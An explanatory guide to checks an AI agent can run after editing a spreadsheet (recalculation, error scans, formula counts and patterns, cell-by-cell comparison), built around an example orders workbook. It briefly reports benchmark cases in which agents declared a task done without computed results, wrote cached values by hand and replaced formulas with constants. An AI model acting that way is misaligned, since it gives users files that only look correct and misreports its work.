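# Checks an AI agent can run on a spreadsheet after editing it

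## What a workbook contains and what a check compares

A spreadsheet workbook is a file of one or more sheets, each a grid of cells. Some cells hold constants, which are typed-in numbers or text, and others hold formulas, which compute a result from other cells. Some people now have AI agents edit their workbooks. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running code or operating other software. An agent can make the change a user wanted but damage something else, while the file still opens and the numbers still look reasonable. To look for such damage, the agent can compare the workbook before and after the edit.

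The DELEGATE-52 benchmark provides evidence that language models do this kind of damage. In it, models edit documents many times with little human checking in between. Each task requires a model to transform a document and then undo the transformation, so the result should match the original. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that strong models lost roughly 19 to 34% of a document's fidelity over 20 such steps, through errors that were sparse but consequential. For Python code, the loss was under 1% on average.

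Microsoft Research also calls the benchmark a stress test that gives the model only simple tools, and notes that production systems can reduce the loss with verification loops. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a particular product will do to a particular workbook. The sparseness of the errors probably matters more. If most edits are clean but an occasional one goes badly wrong without an error message, a person who checks a handful of cells will usually miss it. A program that compares every cell will find the change, but it still needs a way to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones.

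### The orders workbook

One small file, the orders workbook, is the test case for every check. Its first sheet, Orders, has headings in row 1, six orders in rows 2 to 7 and a total in row 8.

| Row | A: order ID | B: customer | C: quantity | D: unit price | E: line total | Result in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1001 | Adams | 3 | 10 | =C2*D2 | 30 |
| 3 | 1002 | Baker | 5 | 4 | =C3*D3 | 20 |
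| 4 | 1003 | Clark | 2 | 25 | =C4*D4 | 50 |
| 5 | 1004 | Davis | 10 | 3 | =C5*D5 | 30 |
| 6 | 1005 | Evans | 1 | 40 | =C6*D6 | 40 |
| 7 | 1006 | Frank | 6 | 5 | =C7*D7 | 30 |
| 8 | | | | | =SUM(E2:E7) | 200 |

The second sheet, Summary, holds a tax rate of 0.20 in B1. Cell B2 contains =Orders!E8, which fetches the 200 from the other sheet, and B3 contains =B2*(1+B1), which adds tax to give 240. The workbook has nine formulas: six line totals, one sum and two on Summary.

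### How the file stores a cell

An xlsx file is basically a ZIP archive, as openpyxl's *Tutorial* notes, and any archive program can open it. It contains text files in XML, a format that wraps each piece of data in named tags. Microsoft's *Structure of a SpreadsheetML document* lists the main parts, including an XML file for each worksheet, a shared string table that holds one copy of every distinct piece of text in the workbook, and a calculation chain that records the order in which the program last calculated the cells.

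Within a worksheet's file, a constant needs only a value, in a tag named v. A formula cell has a second tag, f, for the text of the formula. In simplified form, cell E8 of the Orders sheet looks like this:

```xml
<c r="E8">
  <f>SUM(E2:E7)</f>
  <v>200</v>
</c>
```

The 200 is the cached value, the last result that a spreadsheet program computed for this formula. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* explains that storing it lets a program show the sheet at once and calculate later. The cached value is optional, and if it is missing, the program that opens the file has to compute it. The format does not require the cached value to match the formula's current result. A file with SUM(E2:E7) and a cached value of 200 is still valid when the six cells now add up to 210.

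Text is stored differently from numbers. For the cell that shows "Adams", the v tag contains only a position in the shared string table, as docx4java's *v (Cell Value)* explains. If a program reorders that table when it saves the file, the stored positions change but the names on the sheet stay the same. A comparison of the raw XML would then report differences that no user could see, so a check should compare the decoded formula, number or text at each address.

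### Editing through a library or through a live program

Many agents edit workbooks with a few lines of Python and a library such as openpyxl, which reads and writes the file without running a spreadsheet program. openpyxl's *Simple Formualae* states that the library never evaluates a formula, so changing a quantity through openpyxl updates that constant but none of the results that depend on it.

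The values a reader then sees in the file depend on the library. Apache POI's *Formula Evaluation*, from the documentation of a similar library for Java, gives an example in which A1 and B1 both hold 1 and C1 adds them, giving 2. A program changes A1 to 2 and saves the file. When Excel opens it, C1 still shows 2, because that was the cached value and nothing triggered a new calculation. The Java library can recalculate, but only when the programmer tells it to. By contrast, Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of instructions for its Claude models on spreadsheet work, warns that openpyxl writes formulas without cached values, so software that reads cached values gets nothing from any formula cell.

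Suppose an agent raises Adams's quantity in C2 from 3 to 4. The line total should become 40, the sum 210 and the figure with tax 252. A file with stale cached values still shows 30, 200 and 240. A file saved by openpyxl has blanks for all nine results until a program calculates them. The blanks are the lesser problem because they are easier to notice than a normal-looking number like 240.

openpyxl has another trap, and it affects how an agent takes its "before" picture. The library loads a workbook either with its formulas or with its cached values, and one load cannot provide both. A full record therefore takes two loads. If the agent then saves the copy that it loaded for values, every formula in the file becomes a constant for good, as Anthropic warns. In the orders workbook, nine formulas would turn into nine typed numbers, and the sheets would look exactly as they did before. Other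 material can vanish on a save too. openpyxl drops drawn shapes from existing files, and it drops macros (small programs stored in the workbook) unless the agent sets an option to keep them.

Agents can also work inside a live spreadsheet program. Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and Microsoft's Copilot edit the workbook the user has open, and Excel does the calculations. Anthropic says that dependent cells recalculate after Claude updates a value, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel* says that calculations run directly in Excel. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot can edit only workbooks with calculation set to Automatic, which should rule out most stale results.

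A spreadsheet program uses a dependency graph, which links each formula to the cells it reads, to decide what to recompute. When a cell changes, the program follows the links to find every formula that depends on it, directly or through other formulas, and evaluates them in sequence (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs*). After a change to C2, for example, the program recomputes E2, then E8, then B2 and B3 on Summary. In the two collections of real spreadsheets that Tang and colleagues examined, a single cell could have as many as 300,000 dependents.

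Live editing keeps results up to date, but a formula that points at the wrong row still gives a wrong result. Live editing also makes the original easier to lose. Copilot's changes save automatically, and Microsoft recommends working on a copy of any critical workbook. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* gives much the same advice for important files.

### Which differences to expect

Comparing two versions of a workbook produces a list of differences, and the agent has to separate the intended ones from the rest. The edit scope is the set of cells, rows and sheets that the request allows the agent to change, including the necessary consequences of those changes. If the request is to change Adams's quantity to 4, the edit scope contains the constant in C2 and the results in E2, E8, Summary B2 and Summary B3, but not the formulas that produce those results. E2 should change from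 30 to 40, and its formula should still be =C2*D2.

Anthropic's instructions include a rule that can serve as the edit scope for existing files. Claude should find the cells the workbook marks for input, often by font colour or shading, write only in those cells, and leave every existing formula unchanged. This is about right for changing a quantity or tax rate. It is too strict for adding an order, which needs a new line-total formula and a longer SUM range, so the agent then has to work out the edit scope from the request.

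Inside and outside the edit scope, the agent can also state properties of the workbook as a whole. An invariant is a property that a given edit must leave unchanged, or change only by a predictable amount. The word "given" matters, because the same property can have a different correct value after a different edit. A sort must keep the number of orders at six. Adding one order must raise it to seven, and a count of six would then mean that the new order is missing or has overwritten an old one. For the orders workbook, some correct outcomes are:

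| Edit | Order rows | Formulas | Orders total | Total with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | 200 | 240 |
| Sort the orders by customer, Z to A | 6 | 9 | 200 | 240 |
| Add order 1007, 2 units at 15 | 7 | 10 | 230 | 276 |
| Change Adams's quantity from 3 to 4 | 6 | 9 | 210 | 252 |
| Change the tax rate from 0.20 to 0.25 | 6 | 9 | 200 | 250 |
| Delete order 1005 | 5 | 8 | 160 | 192 |

Some requests, such as "Remove the duplicate orders", don't specify how many rows to delete. The agent can still calculate the expected row count before editing by counting the repeated order IDs in the original file. If it calculates the expected count from the edited file instead, the check will pass whatever the edit did.

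An invariant that doesn't fit the edit causes false alarms. For example, an agent that requires a total to stay the same will raise one every time a user corrects a price, and after enough false alarms people stop reading them.

### Snapshot, edit, recalculate, compare

Before editing, the agent takes a snapshot of the workbook to compare with the edited file later. A useful snapshot includes an untouched copy of the file under another name, because openpyxl overwrites an existing file without warning when it saves. It also includes an inventory taken from that copy, which lists the formula or constant at each address, the cached values, and any counts the invariants need.

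The cached values in the original may be stale. If someone edited the file with a library and never recalculated it, the new results will differ from the old ones even where the agent changed nothing. The agent can avoid this by recalculating a second copy of the original and taking the "before" results from that copy. Using the same calculation engine for both versions helps, since engines differ in what they can compute. Apache POI lists about 140 built-in functions for its engine, while the file format defines more than 300.

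Then the agent makes the edit and saves it, preferably to a new file. Next, a spreadsheet engine recalculates every formula. A live program with automatic calculation will already have done this. If the agent edited the file with a library, it has to start the recalculation itself, for example with the LibreOffice script that comes with Anthropic's instructions.

Only now does a comparison of results mean much. For the change to Adams's quantity, a correct edit produces exactly five differences:

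| Cell | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders C2 | 3 | 4 |
| Orders E2 | 30 | 40 |
| Orders E8 | 200 | 210 |
| Summary B2 | 200 | 210 |
| Summary B3 | 240 | 252 |

A sixth difference, such as a new unit price for Evans, is outside the edit scope and needs an explanation. A missing difference also needs one. If B3 still shows 240 after recalculation, it no longer depends on C2, perhaps because a constant has replaced a formula. A comparison that only looks for unexpected changes would miss this, so the agent must also check that the expected changes appeared.

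If the comparison reveals a fault with an obvious cause, the agent can fix it, then recalculate and rerun the whole comparison, because the fix is another edit and can introduce new faults. If the agent can't explain a difference, it is safer to restore the copy and start over.

On a long job, the agent should take a new snapshot before each edit and also keep the first one. If the third edit accidentally changes Evans's unit price and the comparison misses it, the snapshot for the fourth edit will contain the wrong price. Every later comparison will use that price as the reference, and only the first snapshot will still have the original 40.

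## Recalculating and scanning for error values: the script in Anthropic's spreadsheet skill

Recalculation is the easiest part of the comparison to automate, and Anthropic's spreadsheet skill includes a script for it, recalc.py. A skill is a folder of instructions and small programs that a model loads when a task needs them. This one seems to be part of Claude's file-creation feature, as the developer Simon Willison noted. A public registry lists about 186,000 installs of the skill, so many agents probably check their edits with this script.

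### From workbook to report

Anthropic (2025) published the script's source code. In the January 2026 version, the script first installs a macro in LibreOffice, a free office suite that can run without opening a window. The macro recalculates everything, saves the file and closes it. The script then opens the workbook in LibreOffice, with a default time limit of 30 seconds.

The calculateAll command recalculates every formula. Apache OpenOffice's *interface XCalculatable* also describes calculate, which recalculates only formulas whose inputs have changed since they were last computed. The full command is safer here because a file that LibreOffice has just opened has no record of which cells an agent changed earlier.

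Saving overwrites the workbook. The script then reads the cached value of every cell on every sheet and searches the text for seven error values, the codes a spreadsheet program shows when it can't compute a formula. Finally, it loads the file again and counts the formulas.

Suppose an agent types "3 units" instead of 3 into C2 of the orders workbook. The script's report would look like this:

```json
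{
  "status": "errors_found",
  "total_errors": 4,
  "error_summary": {
    "#VALUE!": {
      "count": 4,
      "locations": ["Orders!E2", "Orders!E8", "Summary!B2", "Summary!B3"]
    }
  },
  "total_formulas": 9
}
```

The agent has to read this report, not just the exit code, which is the number a program returns when it ends (zero normally means success). Anthropic warns that the current version of the script exits with zero even when it has found errors. It returns another number only if the recalculation failed. The January code exits with zero in both cases.

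More seriously, that older code still scans the file on disk if LibreOffice times out. After an openpyxl save, that file has no cached values, so the scan finds no error codes. For the orders workbook, the script would report "success", nine formulas and no errors, although LibreOffice had calculated nothing. An agent can guard against this by checking afterwards that every formula cell has a cached value. A few blanks can be legitimate, since a formula that returns empty text also reads as blank.

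The text search also matches an error code anywhere in a cell, so a note reading "fixed the #REF! in March" counts as an error. The January list lacks #CALC!, which Microsoft says Excel shows for cases its engine doesn't support, such as a formula that returns an empty set.

### What each error value points to

Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014), in *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, compare error values to run-time errors in software. The formula is grammatically valid, but faulty input or a missing reference breaks it when it runs. The type of error often gives a good first guess at what the edit did wrong:

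| Error value | Meaning | An edit to the orders workbook that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| #REF! | A reference is invalid | Deleting the unit price column in Excel, which breaks all nine formulas |
| #NAME? | The program doesn't recognise a name in the formula | Writing =SUMM(E2:E7) |
| #VALUE! | An input has the wrong type | Typing "3 units" into C2 |
| #DIV/0! | The formula divides by zero or by an empty cell | Adding an average price as =E8/C8, when C8 is empty |
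| #N/A | A lookup found no match | Looking up order 1007 before adding it |

The other two codes are rarer. #NUM! means a number is invalid for the operation, and #NULL! usually means someone typed a space where a comma should separate two ranges.

Errors spread to dependent formulas, so the total is a poor measure of the number of faults. The "3 units" mistake produced four errors, and correcting C2 clears all of them. In the Enron workbooks, Hermans and Murphy-Hill found that an average of 9.6 other formulas depended on each erroneous cell. An agent should therefore trace an error back to the first formula whose inputs are free of errors, and start there.

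### When nothing calculates the results

Anthropic makes the script mandatory for any file with formulas because openpyxl saves formulas without their results. In the openpyxl bug report *Formulas are becoming blank*, a user changed two numbers on one sheet and saved the file. The Python data analysis library pandas then read the formulas on a different sheet as missing values, though it had read the original file correctly.

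*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents failing tasks for this reason. One of the 166 office-type tasks in its benchmark asked for formulas on patient flow and bed capacity in a hospital workbook. The agent wrote the formulas, saved the file and declared the job done. The benchmark's checking program reads cached values, and cell H12, which should have held 612.5, had none. The formulas may well have been correct, but no program had calculated their results.

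In two other tasks the checking program failed because it called a file converter, ssconvert, with the option "--recalculate", which ssconvert rejected as unknown. On one of these tasks, about port traffic, the agent had worked out three percentages by hand and concluded that all its formulas would compute correctly in Excel. The arithmetic was correct, for example (302.5 − 395.4) / 502.0 × 100 ≈ −18.506, but three hand calculations don't test the rest of the formulas in the sheet. It would make sense for an agent to try its recalculation tool on the original file before editing it. If the tool fails there, the edit isn't the cause, and the agent still has time to find another tool.

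In another attempt at the hospital task, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to write the missing results straight into the file's XML as a workaround. This replaced some formulas with constants. The agent discovered the error when it inspected the formulas again, and it rebuilt everything from the original workbook. A script then confirmed that all 167 formula cells had cached values.

That script tested only whether a value was present. When an agent computes the cached values in its own Python code, those values reflect what the agent thinks the formulas return. If a formula points at the wrong row, the file can show the right number until someone recalculates it. A good reason to prefer a spreadsheet engine is that its results don't depend on the agent's assumptions.

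### Clean reports on damaged workbooks

A clean report means only that no formula returned an error value. Anthropic states this limit in the skill and gives off-by-one ranges and references to the wrong row as examples of mistakes the script misses. If an edit shortens the sum in E8 to =SUM(E2:E6), the total falls from 200 to 170 and the figure with tax from 240 to 204, but the script still finds nine formulas and no errors.

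Comparing the recalculated results with the snapshot would reveal that fault, because E8 changed when it should not have. But a new formula has no earlier result to compare with. For new formulas, Anthropic tells Claude to write two or three, check that they fetch the expected values, and only then fill in the rest.

The script can also report zero errors when results are missing. Some newer Excel functions spill, so one formula fills several neighbouring cells. For instance, =SORT(B2:B7) should list all six customers. But a file written by openpyxl lacks the extra information about how far the results extend, so recent builds of LibreOffice fill only the top-left cell. The list then contains only Adams, and the script finds no errors. The older build that Anthropic provides can't evaluate SORT and leaves #NAME? in the cell, which is safer because the script flags it. Anthropic advises avoiding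 these functions and doing the sorting or filtering in Python before writing the cells.

The third limit is that the check can damage a file that links to other workbooks. A linked formula looks like ='[1]Returns Analysis'!$B$2, where [1] stands for a separate workbook. An agent rarely has that workbook, so the cached value is usually the only copy of the data it can reach. openpyxl drops the cached value when it saves. LibreOffice then tries to follow the link, fails, writes #NAME? and deletes every link in the file.

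The current script won't run on a workbook in this state unless the agent forces it to, but the January code has no such check. How often this matters depends on whose workbooks the agent edits. In *Enron versus EUSES*, Jansen (2015) found links to other files in 11% of the spreadsheets from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, including one with 155 such links, and in 1% of an older collection taken mostly from the web.

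An agent should look for such links before its first save with openpyxl, and copy their values out of the original if it finds any. It should also run recalc.py on a copy, because the script overwrites the file it receives and the agent may not want to keep the result.

### Errors that were already in the file

Real workbooks often contain errors before an agent edits them. Hermans and Murphy-Hill scanned 15,770 spreadsheets from Enron's email archive, of which 9,120 had formulas. In 2,205 of those, or 24%, at least one formula returned an error value. #REF! appeared in the most files (931), followed by #N/A (635) and #DIV/0! (580). About 8% of all formulas returned an error, and one workbook had 83,273 such formulas.

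The Enron files date from around 2000 and come from a single company, so 24% is a rough guide to workbooks today. Even if the true figure is half that, requiring every delivered file to be free of errors would often lead an agent to fix errors it wasn't asked to fix. Some of those errors may be deliberate. For example, people use #N/A to leave a gap in a chart.

Anthropic's current instructions allow for errors that predate the edit, but if Claude believes an error is one of these, it must load the original file's cached values and check that cell. For a whole workbook, the agent can list the errors in both versions by sheet, address and type, then subtract the "before" list from the "after" list. If the edit inserted or deleted rows, the agent has to shift the old addresses first. Otherwise an old error that moved from row 40 to row 41 looks like one repair and one new error.

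An edit can remove one error and create another, so comparing totals is not enough. The script also lists error locations, but the list may be incomplete. It now stops at 100 cells per error type, up from 20 in January, and 755 of the Enron workbooks had more than 100 errors. For such files, the agent should run its own scan without a limit. It should also investigate errors that disappear. If a broken formula was unrelated to the edit and its cell now holds a normal number, something may have overwritten the formula with a constant.

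### Where Excel and LibreOffice disagree

The cached values in the original usually come from Excel, while the script's results come from LibreOffice, which has fewer functions. When LibreOffice can't evaluate a function, it replaces a good cached value with #NAME?. According to Anthropic, when LibreOffice can't parse a formula, it also writes the formula back in lower case, which helps to identify the cause.

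A missing prefix can also produce #NAME?. Excel stores the names of functions added after 2007 with the prefix _xlfn., which it hides from the user, but openpyxl writes a formula exactly as the agent typed it. The agent therefore has to write TEXTJOIN, which joins several pieces of text, as _xlfn.TEXTJOIN. CONCAT, IFS, SWITCH, MAXIFS and MINIFS need the prefix too. In this case the mistake is in the agent's formula, and the agent should fix it.

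The recalculated copy of the original, which supplies the "before" results, also helps to separate the engine's effects from the edit's. If a cell in that copy differs from the file as Excel saved it, the engine or a stale cached value caused the difference, not the edit. The before-and-after comparison won't flag a cell that shows #NAME? both times, but if the agent delivers the recalculated file, the user will see #NAME? where there used to be a working result.

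Most ordinary workbooks probably avoid this problem. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found that the Enron collection used only 134 of Excel's 329 functions, and about three quarters of the workbooks with functions used only functions among the 15 most common. But the collection predates XLOOKUP and FILTER, so it understates the risk for workbooks people build now.

### Functions that change on their own

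Some results change because they depend on volatile functions, not because of the edit or the engine. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* calls a function volatile if its value may differ from one moment to the next even when its inputs stay the same. Excel evaluates volatile functions, and everything that depends on them, at every recalculation. They include NOW, TODAY, RAND, OFFSET and INDIRECT.

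If Summary had a cell with =NOW(), its value would differ between the "before" and "after" runs of any edit, and a strict comparison would raise a false alarm. In the Enron collection, Hermans and Murphy-Hill found NOW in 16.7% of the workbooks that used functions and TODAY in 6.0%. OFFSET and INDIRECT, which look up cells by position or by name, cause less trouble because they return the same value each time the program recalculates them, as long as the cells they read haven't changed.

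An agent can find most of the unstable cells by recalculating the original twice and noting which results differ. This misses cells that use TODAY, because its value changes only at midnight. The agent can also catch those by searching the formulas for the names of volatile functions and tracing the cells that depend on them.

The agent could then leave all of these cells out of the comparison of results and check only their formulas. This works for a time stamp that no other cell uses. But if an interest calculation uses TODAY and feeds every total in the workbook, almost nothing would be left to compare. In that case the agent can copy both versions, replace TODAY with the same fixed date in each copy, and recalculate. Any remaining difference is then due to something other than the date.

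## Counting and comparing formulas: an average replaced by a constant

If an agent replaces a formula with the number it currently shows, recalculating the workbook will show no errors or changed values, but the cell will no longer update. One agent seems to have done this in OfficeEditBench, a benchmark that tests edits to existing office files.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports results for the AI products WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex. In task OBM-034, WorkBuddy delivered a workbook with the correct values. The file passed the checks on its recalculated numbers and chart, but failed the checks for editable formulas and for whether the result changed with its source data. The person who ran WorkBuddy reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The check results fit this explanation but don't show how the damage happened. Codex passed every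 check on the same task.

The benchmark has 170 tasks on workbooks, presentations and documents. Each task lists what has to change and what has to stay the same, and an output passes only if it meets every requirement. On the 70 medium tasks, WorkBuddy made all the requested changes in 45, but eight of those outputs (18%) still failed. Codex made all the requested changes in 49, and five of those (10%) failed. A user who checked only the requested changes would have accepted all 13 failed files. The percentages don't measure how often formulas were damaged, because only 30 of the 70 tasks were mainly about spreadsheets. Nobody has independently reviewed the automatic verdicts.

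Wu and Wu also tested the checks. They prepared 50 files, each with the correct edit plus one unrelated change, such as an overwritten cell on a sheet called Purchases. The checks rejected all 50 and accepted all 50 correct reference files. The damaged files still averaged 90 points out of 100, because untouched content counted for only 10 points. An agent that combines its checks into one score could easily accept the same kind of file, so it should require every check to pass.

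The benchmark has an advantage that an agent lacks: its designers knew in advance which cells should change.

### Counting formulas

Suppose an agent overwrites Clark's line total, cell E4 in the orders workbook, with the number 50. The sheet still shows 50 for Clark, 200 for all orders and 240 with tax, but the workbook now has eight formulas instead of nine. If someone later raises Clark's quantity from 2 to 3, the line total should become 75, the sum 225 and the total with tax 270, but none of them change.

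Counting the formulas takes almost no extra work because Anthropic's recalc.py already reports the count. The agent only has to run the script on a copy of the original file as well, then compare the edited file's count with the number it expects for that edit, such as ten after adding order 1007.

Counting formulas separately for each sheet is slightly better, because a gain on one sheet can't offset a loss on another. One open-source spreadsheet skill includes an instruction for agents to get these counts before any edit.

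Counting formulas still misses many errors. If the agent overwrites the formula in E4 but also puts =SUM(C2:C7) in C8 to show the number of units sold, the Orders sheet still has nine formulas. The count also stays at nine if the agent shortens the sum in E8 to =SUM(E2:E6), although the orders total falls to 170.

### The data_only trap

Counting formulas is most useful for catching a mistake that removes all of them at once, which happens when an agent loads a workbook in openpyxl with data_only=True and then saves it. According to openpyxl's documentation, this option makes the load_workbook function return stored values instead of formulas. After such a save, the count for the orders workbook drops from nine to zero.

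People made this mistake long before AI agents did. In the 2015 mailing list thread *How to save in openpyxl without losing formulae?*, a user loaded a workbook with data_only=True to read its values, then changed and saved it. The sums were still there, but clicking on a cell no longer showed a formula.

An agent can cause a worse version of this error while checking its own work. After saving its edit with openpyxl, it might reopen the file with data_only=True to look at the total. Every formula cell comes back empty, as Anthropic warns, because nothing has recalculated the file yet. If the agent then corrects a typo and saves, it replaces the nine formulas with blank cells and loses their results too.

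The agent can reduce the risk by adding read_only=True whenever it loads a file only for its values, since openpyxl doesn't allow edits to a workbook in that mode. It should also count the formulas after every save. If the count has dropped to zero, the agent should go back to the snapshot, because it can't work out the original formulas from the numbers alone.

### Comparing formula patterns

To find changes that a count misses, the agent has to compare what the formulas do. Comparing their text directly is awkward, because =C2*D2 and =C3*D3 are different strings that perform the same calculation. R1C1 notation removes this difference by writing each reference relative to the formula's own cell. R stands for row, C stands for column, and a number in brackets gives the distance, so RC[-2] means "same row, two columns to the left". All six line totals become =RC[-2]*RC[-1], which is their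 formula pattern.

The agent can then group neighbouring cells that share a pattern. The nine formulas in the orders workbook fall into four regions:

| Region | Formula pattern | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Orders E2:E7 | =RC[-2]*RC[-1] | 6 |
| Orders E8 | =SUM(R[-6]C:R[-1]C) | 1 |
| Summary B2 | =Orders!R[6]C[3] | 1 |
| Summary B3 | =R[-1]C*(1+R[-2]C) | 1 |

Overwriting E4 splits the first region into E2:E3 and E5:E7, with a constant between them. A new formula in C8 adds a separate region, so the loss of the formula in E4 still shows. Shortening the sum changes the pattern in E8 to =SUM(R[-6]C:R[-2]C). The table would be the same length if the sheet had 10,000 orders, which makes it practical for a language model to read in full.

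Agents often seem to write inconsistent formulas. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which models write out repeated formulas by hand but don't adjust the references from row to row. In the orders workbook, this could put =C4*D4 in E5, which would charge Davis 50 instead of 30. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of finance tasks, reports that on some of the harder tasks, Claude's web version produced inconsistent formulas across ranges that should have been uniform. Anthropic's skill describes a single edited cell in the middle of a row as the most common silent error in financial models.

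openpyxl gives formulas in ordinary notation, but it includes a tool called Translator that shifts references as Excel does when a user fills a formula down a column. The agent can translate E2's formula to E3 and check that the result equals what is actually there, then continue down the column.

### DiffXL, an early structural comparison

Comparing workbooks by region long predates AI agents. *An approach for the automated risk assessment of structural differences between spreadsheets* (Hunt, 2009) proposed a method called DiffXL for companies whose spreadsheets changed without anyone documenting or testing the changes. In the typical accident Hunt described, a user typed a number over a formula to get around a known error in the source data, and then saved the file.

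DiffXL divides each sheet into rectangles of cells that either all have the same R1C1 formula or all have no formula, and lists each rectangle's position, size and formula. In Hunt's example, someone had typed 96.105 into the middle of a column of five cells that should all have had the same formula. The list therefore had three entries for that column (two formula cells, one constant, two formula cells) instead of one.

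DiffXL can store either all the values in a rectangle of constants or just a checksum. The commercial version used CRC-32, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a changed rectangle is very unlikely to produce the old checksum. A checksum shows that a rectangle has changed but not which cell, so someone has to open both files to find it.

Hunt also gave each type of change a default risk level. Changing a header was medium risk, for instance, and turning a number into text was high. He rated sorting as low risk, which is too low for an agent's edits because a faulty sort can mix up the records without changing a formula. He acknowledged that such ratings are subjective and asked whether three low-risk changes should add up to a low, medium or high risk.

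### Checking formulas that have no earlier version

A before-and-after comparison can't judge a column the agent has just created, but the agent can compare the new formulas with each other. *ExceLint* (Barowy, Berger and Zorn, 2018) does this for a whole workbook. It looks for rectangular regions of similar formulas and flags a cell if changing it to match its neighbours would make the layout simpler. On 70 spreadsheets, it took a median of 5 seconds each. Its median precision (the share of flags that were real errors) and median recall (the share of real errors it flagged) were both 100%.

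ExceLint compares the relative positions of the cells that formulas refer to and ignores the operations the formulas perform. It converts each reference to an offset from the formula's cell and adds up the offsets. For =C4*D4 in E4, the offsets are two columns left and one column left, which sum to three. The sum is the same for =C4+D4, so if an agent swapped the multiplication for an addition, Clark's line total would fall from 50 to 27 and ExceLint would not detect the change. The R1C1 pattern would change, so the agent should compare patterns wherever it has an earlier version. However, comparing patterns raises a false alarm when =A1+B1 is rewritten as =SUM(A1:B1), while ExceLint treats the two as equivalent.

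A lone total such as E8 has no similar formulas beside it to compare with. Excel has a separate rule for this, called "Formulas which omit cells in a region". Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* gives the example of =SUM(D2:D4) in D8, with more numbers in D5 to D7. The same rule would flag the shortened sum in E8. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Excel has the rule because the problem is so common. Excel shows the warning only as a small triangle on the screen, so an agent that works through openpyxl has to write its own test. For a sum directly below a column of numbers, it can check that the range reaches the last number.

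### Comparing every cell outside the edit scope

Formula patterns don't cover constants. If an agent changes Adams's quantity and also turns the customer "Baker" into "Barker", no formula changes and neither does any total. To catch this, the agent has to compare the contents of every cell that the request doesn't allow it to change:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

def contents(path):
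    wb = load_workbook(path)          # formulas, not values
    return {(ws.title, c.coordinate): c.value
            for ws in wb.worksheets
            for row in ws.iter_rows()
            for c in row if c.value is not None}

before = contents("original.xlsx")
after = contents("edited.xlsx")
scope = {("Orders", "C2")}

changed = {k for k in before.keys() | after.keys()
           if before.get(k) != after.get(k)}
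print("Unexpected:", changed - scope)
print("Missing:", scope - changed)
```

The orders workbook has 39 filled cells. When the agent changes Adams's quantity, only C2 should have new contents, and the other 38 cells must match the original. The results in four of those cells will change, but their formulas won't. The code goes through the addresses in both files, so it also finds cells the agent emptied or filled.

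This comparison catches the overwritten E4, the shortened sum, the swapped multiplication and the misspelled customer. It also catches a number that has become text, another fault that *MBABench* found. If Clark's unit price changes from 25 to the text "25", Excel still multiplies it correctly, so the fault doesn't show in the results.

Reading back only the edited cells is a much weaker check. Nous Research's spreadsheet skill for its Hermes agent recommends doing this after an edit and also checking that any new formulas are present. Reading back the edited cells can confirm that C2 now holds 4, but it won't find damage on another sheet.

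Some damage lies outside the cells. On the easy tier of OfficeEditBench, Codex made the requested change in all 50 tasks but failed eight of them, each time because a hidden sheet named Lists had become visible. Hunt points out that macros, named ranges and data connections can also alter how a workbook behaves. For example, if the tax formula on Summary used the name TaxRate instead of B1, an agent could make the tax wrong by pointing that name at another cell, and the formula's text would stay the same. The snapshot should therefore include the sheets' visibility and the definitions of any names. *SheetAlign* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) compares sheet structure and formatting, as well as values and formulas, to test whether two programs have produced the same workbook.

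### Correct edits that raise false alarms

The comparison is reliable only if the declared edit scope is accurate. In OBM-035, another OfficeEditBench task, Codex was asked for a separate list of cancelled flights. It added a row for them, and the checker marked that row as content that should not have changed. Wu and Wu found other problems with Codex's output on this task, but the row looks like a reasonable response to the request. An agent that lists only the most obvious target cells will get similar false alarms.

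Adding an order affects formulas beyond the new row. If the agent inserts order 1007 above the total, the line-total region grows from six cells to seven. The sum moves to E9 and has to cover one more row, and Summary B2 has to refer to the sum's new location. These changes are correct, but a comparison by address reports every cell that moved. The agent should first match each old row to its new position, then list the formulas it expects to change. A dependency comparison can check whether those formulas refer to the right cells.

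Sometimes the purpose of an edit is to change a formula. Microsoft's *Basic tasks in Spreadsheet Compare* describes a tool that compares two workbooks cell by cell and colours the differences by type. In its example, a formula that added up only three quarters of the year, =SUM(B5:D5), is corrected to =SUM(B5:E5). The tool would flag the opposite change in the same way. A user may also ask the agent to freeze Clark's line total at 50 so that later price changes don't affect it. The formula count should then fall to eight, and a count of nine would mean that the agent hadn't made the change.

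Comparing too strictly also causes false alarms. An agent might rewrite =C2*D2 as =D2*C2, which changes the text but not the result. If the request didn't call for that change, the agent should probably still restore the original. In task OBM-037, Codex put the exact figure of 20.075477 million megawatt-hours in a chart, and the checker rejected it because the reference value was rounded to 20.0755. An agent can avoid this kind of error by allowing a small tolerance for calculated results, while still requiring an exact match for constants it had no reason to touch.

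## Comparing dependencies: a row inserted without updating references

A formula can become wrong even if its text stays the same, because the data it used to read has moved to another cell. This can easily happen when a program inserts a row with openpyxl. According to openpyxl's *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells*, the library doesn't adjust formulas, tables or charts when rows or columns are inserted or deleted, so the code that calls it has to.

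### One new order and two wrong references

Suppose a user asks for a new order, 1007, with 4 units at 5 each. The agent calls insert_rows(8), fills in the new row and writes =C8*D8 in E8. The old total moves down to E9, but its formula stays the same:

| Cell | Formula in the edited file | Result | Correct formula | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders E8 | =C8*D8 | 20 | =C8*D8 | 20 |
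| Orders E9 | =SUM(E2:E7) | 200 | =SUM(E2:E8) | 220 |
| Summary B2 | =Orders!E8 | 20 | =Orders!E9 | 220 |
| Summary B3 | =B2*(1+B1) | 24 | =B2*(1+B1) | 264 |

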